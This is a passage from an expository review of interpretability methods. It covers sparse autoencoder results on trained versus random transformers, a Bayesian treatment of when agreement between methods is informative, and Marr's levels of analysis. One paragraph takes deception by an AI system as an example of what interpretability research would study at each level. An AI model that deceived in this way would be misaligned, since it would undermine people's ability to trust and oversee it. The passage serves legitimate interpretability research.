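A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE from texts that activated it. Using only the description, the model then judged whether highlighted words in new examples activated the latent. Descriptions for the noise version scored near chance. Descriptions for the randomised models scored much closer to those for the trained model, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. Reconstruction measures also tended to differ more clearly between the noise version and the rest than between trained and random weights. Repeating some of the experiments with a billion tokens gave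 similar results.

One explanation is that text is already sparse, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz + ε, where z lists a few active features, D holds their directions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which contains the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE could recover them even though the layer has learned nothing. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear function also made their inputs look sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

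There are several reasons to doubt that this shows SAEs find nothing real. A random transformer still computes something, and an SAE may describe it correctly. For example, one latent in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers". That description of the latent is accurate, even though it doesn't describe anything the model had learned. Earlier studies also found clear differences between trained and random models, in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess. Heap and colleagues argue that useful concepts in chess may not be sparse as words are. The gap was also wider in the smaller Pythia models than in the larger ones, and Heap and colleagues' own evidence comes from one family of models.

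The same study also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the average scores don't reflect. In randomised models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models can have more meaningful latents, but argue that a high average score doesn't show this.

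Korznikov and colleagues later used a different control, in which the language model was trained but part of the SAE was random. They either froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting weights, or kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above during training. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones.

| Score | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
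|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These controls are less random than they may sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent that stays this close to its starting point can therefore still learn a great deal. Fixing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent activates, which is what the written descriptions are about. The experiment supports the paper's narrower conclusion that these scores can't be used to certify a dictionary, because quite different dictionaries achieve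 similar scores.

### What agreement between methods proves

A single method's score can be high for the wrong reasons. Adding a second method gives less protection against this if both methods make the same mistakes.

Suppose a structure has a prior probability of 0.5 of being real. A method reports it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it isn't. After one positive report, the probability that the structure is real is

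(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If a second method has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first method's, two positive reports give

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.94.

But if the methods always err together, the second report was certain once the first had come in, and the probability stays at 0.8. For cases in between, suppose the second method repeats the first one's result with probability c and otherwise gives an independent result. Two positive reports are then

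(0.8c + 0.64(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.04(1 − c))

times as likely if the structure is real as if it isn't.

| Share of results that simply repeat (c) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the structure is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 |

A less accurate method can therefore be just as good a check if it is independent of the first. If it gives a positive result with probability 0.6 when the structure is real and 0.4 when it is absent, a positive result multiplies the first method's ratio of 4 by 1.5, giving 6. A more accurate method that repeats half of the first method's results gives the same ratio.

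Comparing two methods is informative when they test the same claim but fail in different ways. RSA and CKA are too closely related to make a good pair, as are lasso and elastic net. Similarity fusion and voting over unit rankings do not remove this problem, because both reward agreement whatever its cause. ACDC and EAP-IG search differently, but if they use the same corrupted inputs, a badly chosen input can mislead both.

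A probe and a patching experiment make a better pair for testing the claim that a network uses a certain direction to represent a concept. The probe can find information that the network ignores, while the patch can activate a dormant pathway. To keep these errors as separate as possible, the patch should test the direction the probe found, on inputs that were not used to find it. Researchers who search for a new direction that patches well are testing a different claim.

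Disagreement, too, is informative only if both methods test the same claim. If two independent methods with the error rates above give opposite results for that claim, the evidence cancels out and the probability that the claim is true returns to 0.5.

Researchers don't know a method's error rates in advance, so they need tests on known and untrained networks. With planted circuits, they can estimate how often a method finds real connections, how often it reports false ones, and how often two methods report the same false ones. Untrained networks help test claims about what a network has learned. If a method gives a positive report on random networks as often as on trained ones, its likelihood ratio for such a claim is 1, and the report doesn't change the claim's probability. Agreement between two such methods doesn't change it either, if their errors are independent. All these estimates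 are useful only if they carry over from small or artificial networks to the one under study.

### Different tools for different levels

He and colleagues give another reason to combine methods, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. They argue that each of these levels needs its own tools because a description of one can't replace a description of another. For example, studying one bird alone would never reveal a rule that birds in a flock follow, such as steering towards their neighbours' average heading.

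Their example is deception by an AI system. At the first level, researchers would ask under what conditions the model gives false answers and what counts as lying. At the second, they would ask how it represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an answer. At the third, they would look for the layers, heads or units responsible. In the view of He and colleagues, interpretability research has concentrated on the third level and neglected the first.

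The levels also constrain one another. Knowing what a system computes narrows the search for possible algorithms, and knowing its parts rules out algorithms those parts couldn't run. An inconsistency between levels is a reason to investigate further. This argument rests on experience in neuroscience rather than on tests of combined methods, but it fits the calculation above because a behavioural test and an ablation are likely to fail for different reasons.

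Findings at two levels can be consistent without confirming each other. If a network gives the right share of "x" in every text, it may be marking each "x" and averaging the marks, but the result fits any other correct method of counting equally well. Intervening on the marks tests this explanation more severely. In the text "xacx", changing the mark for "a" from 0 to 1 should raise the final output from 1/2 to 3/4, which would be unlikely if the network didn't use the marks this way.
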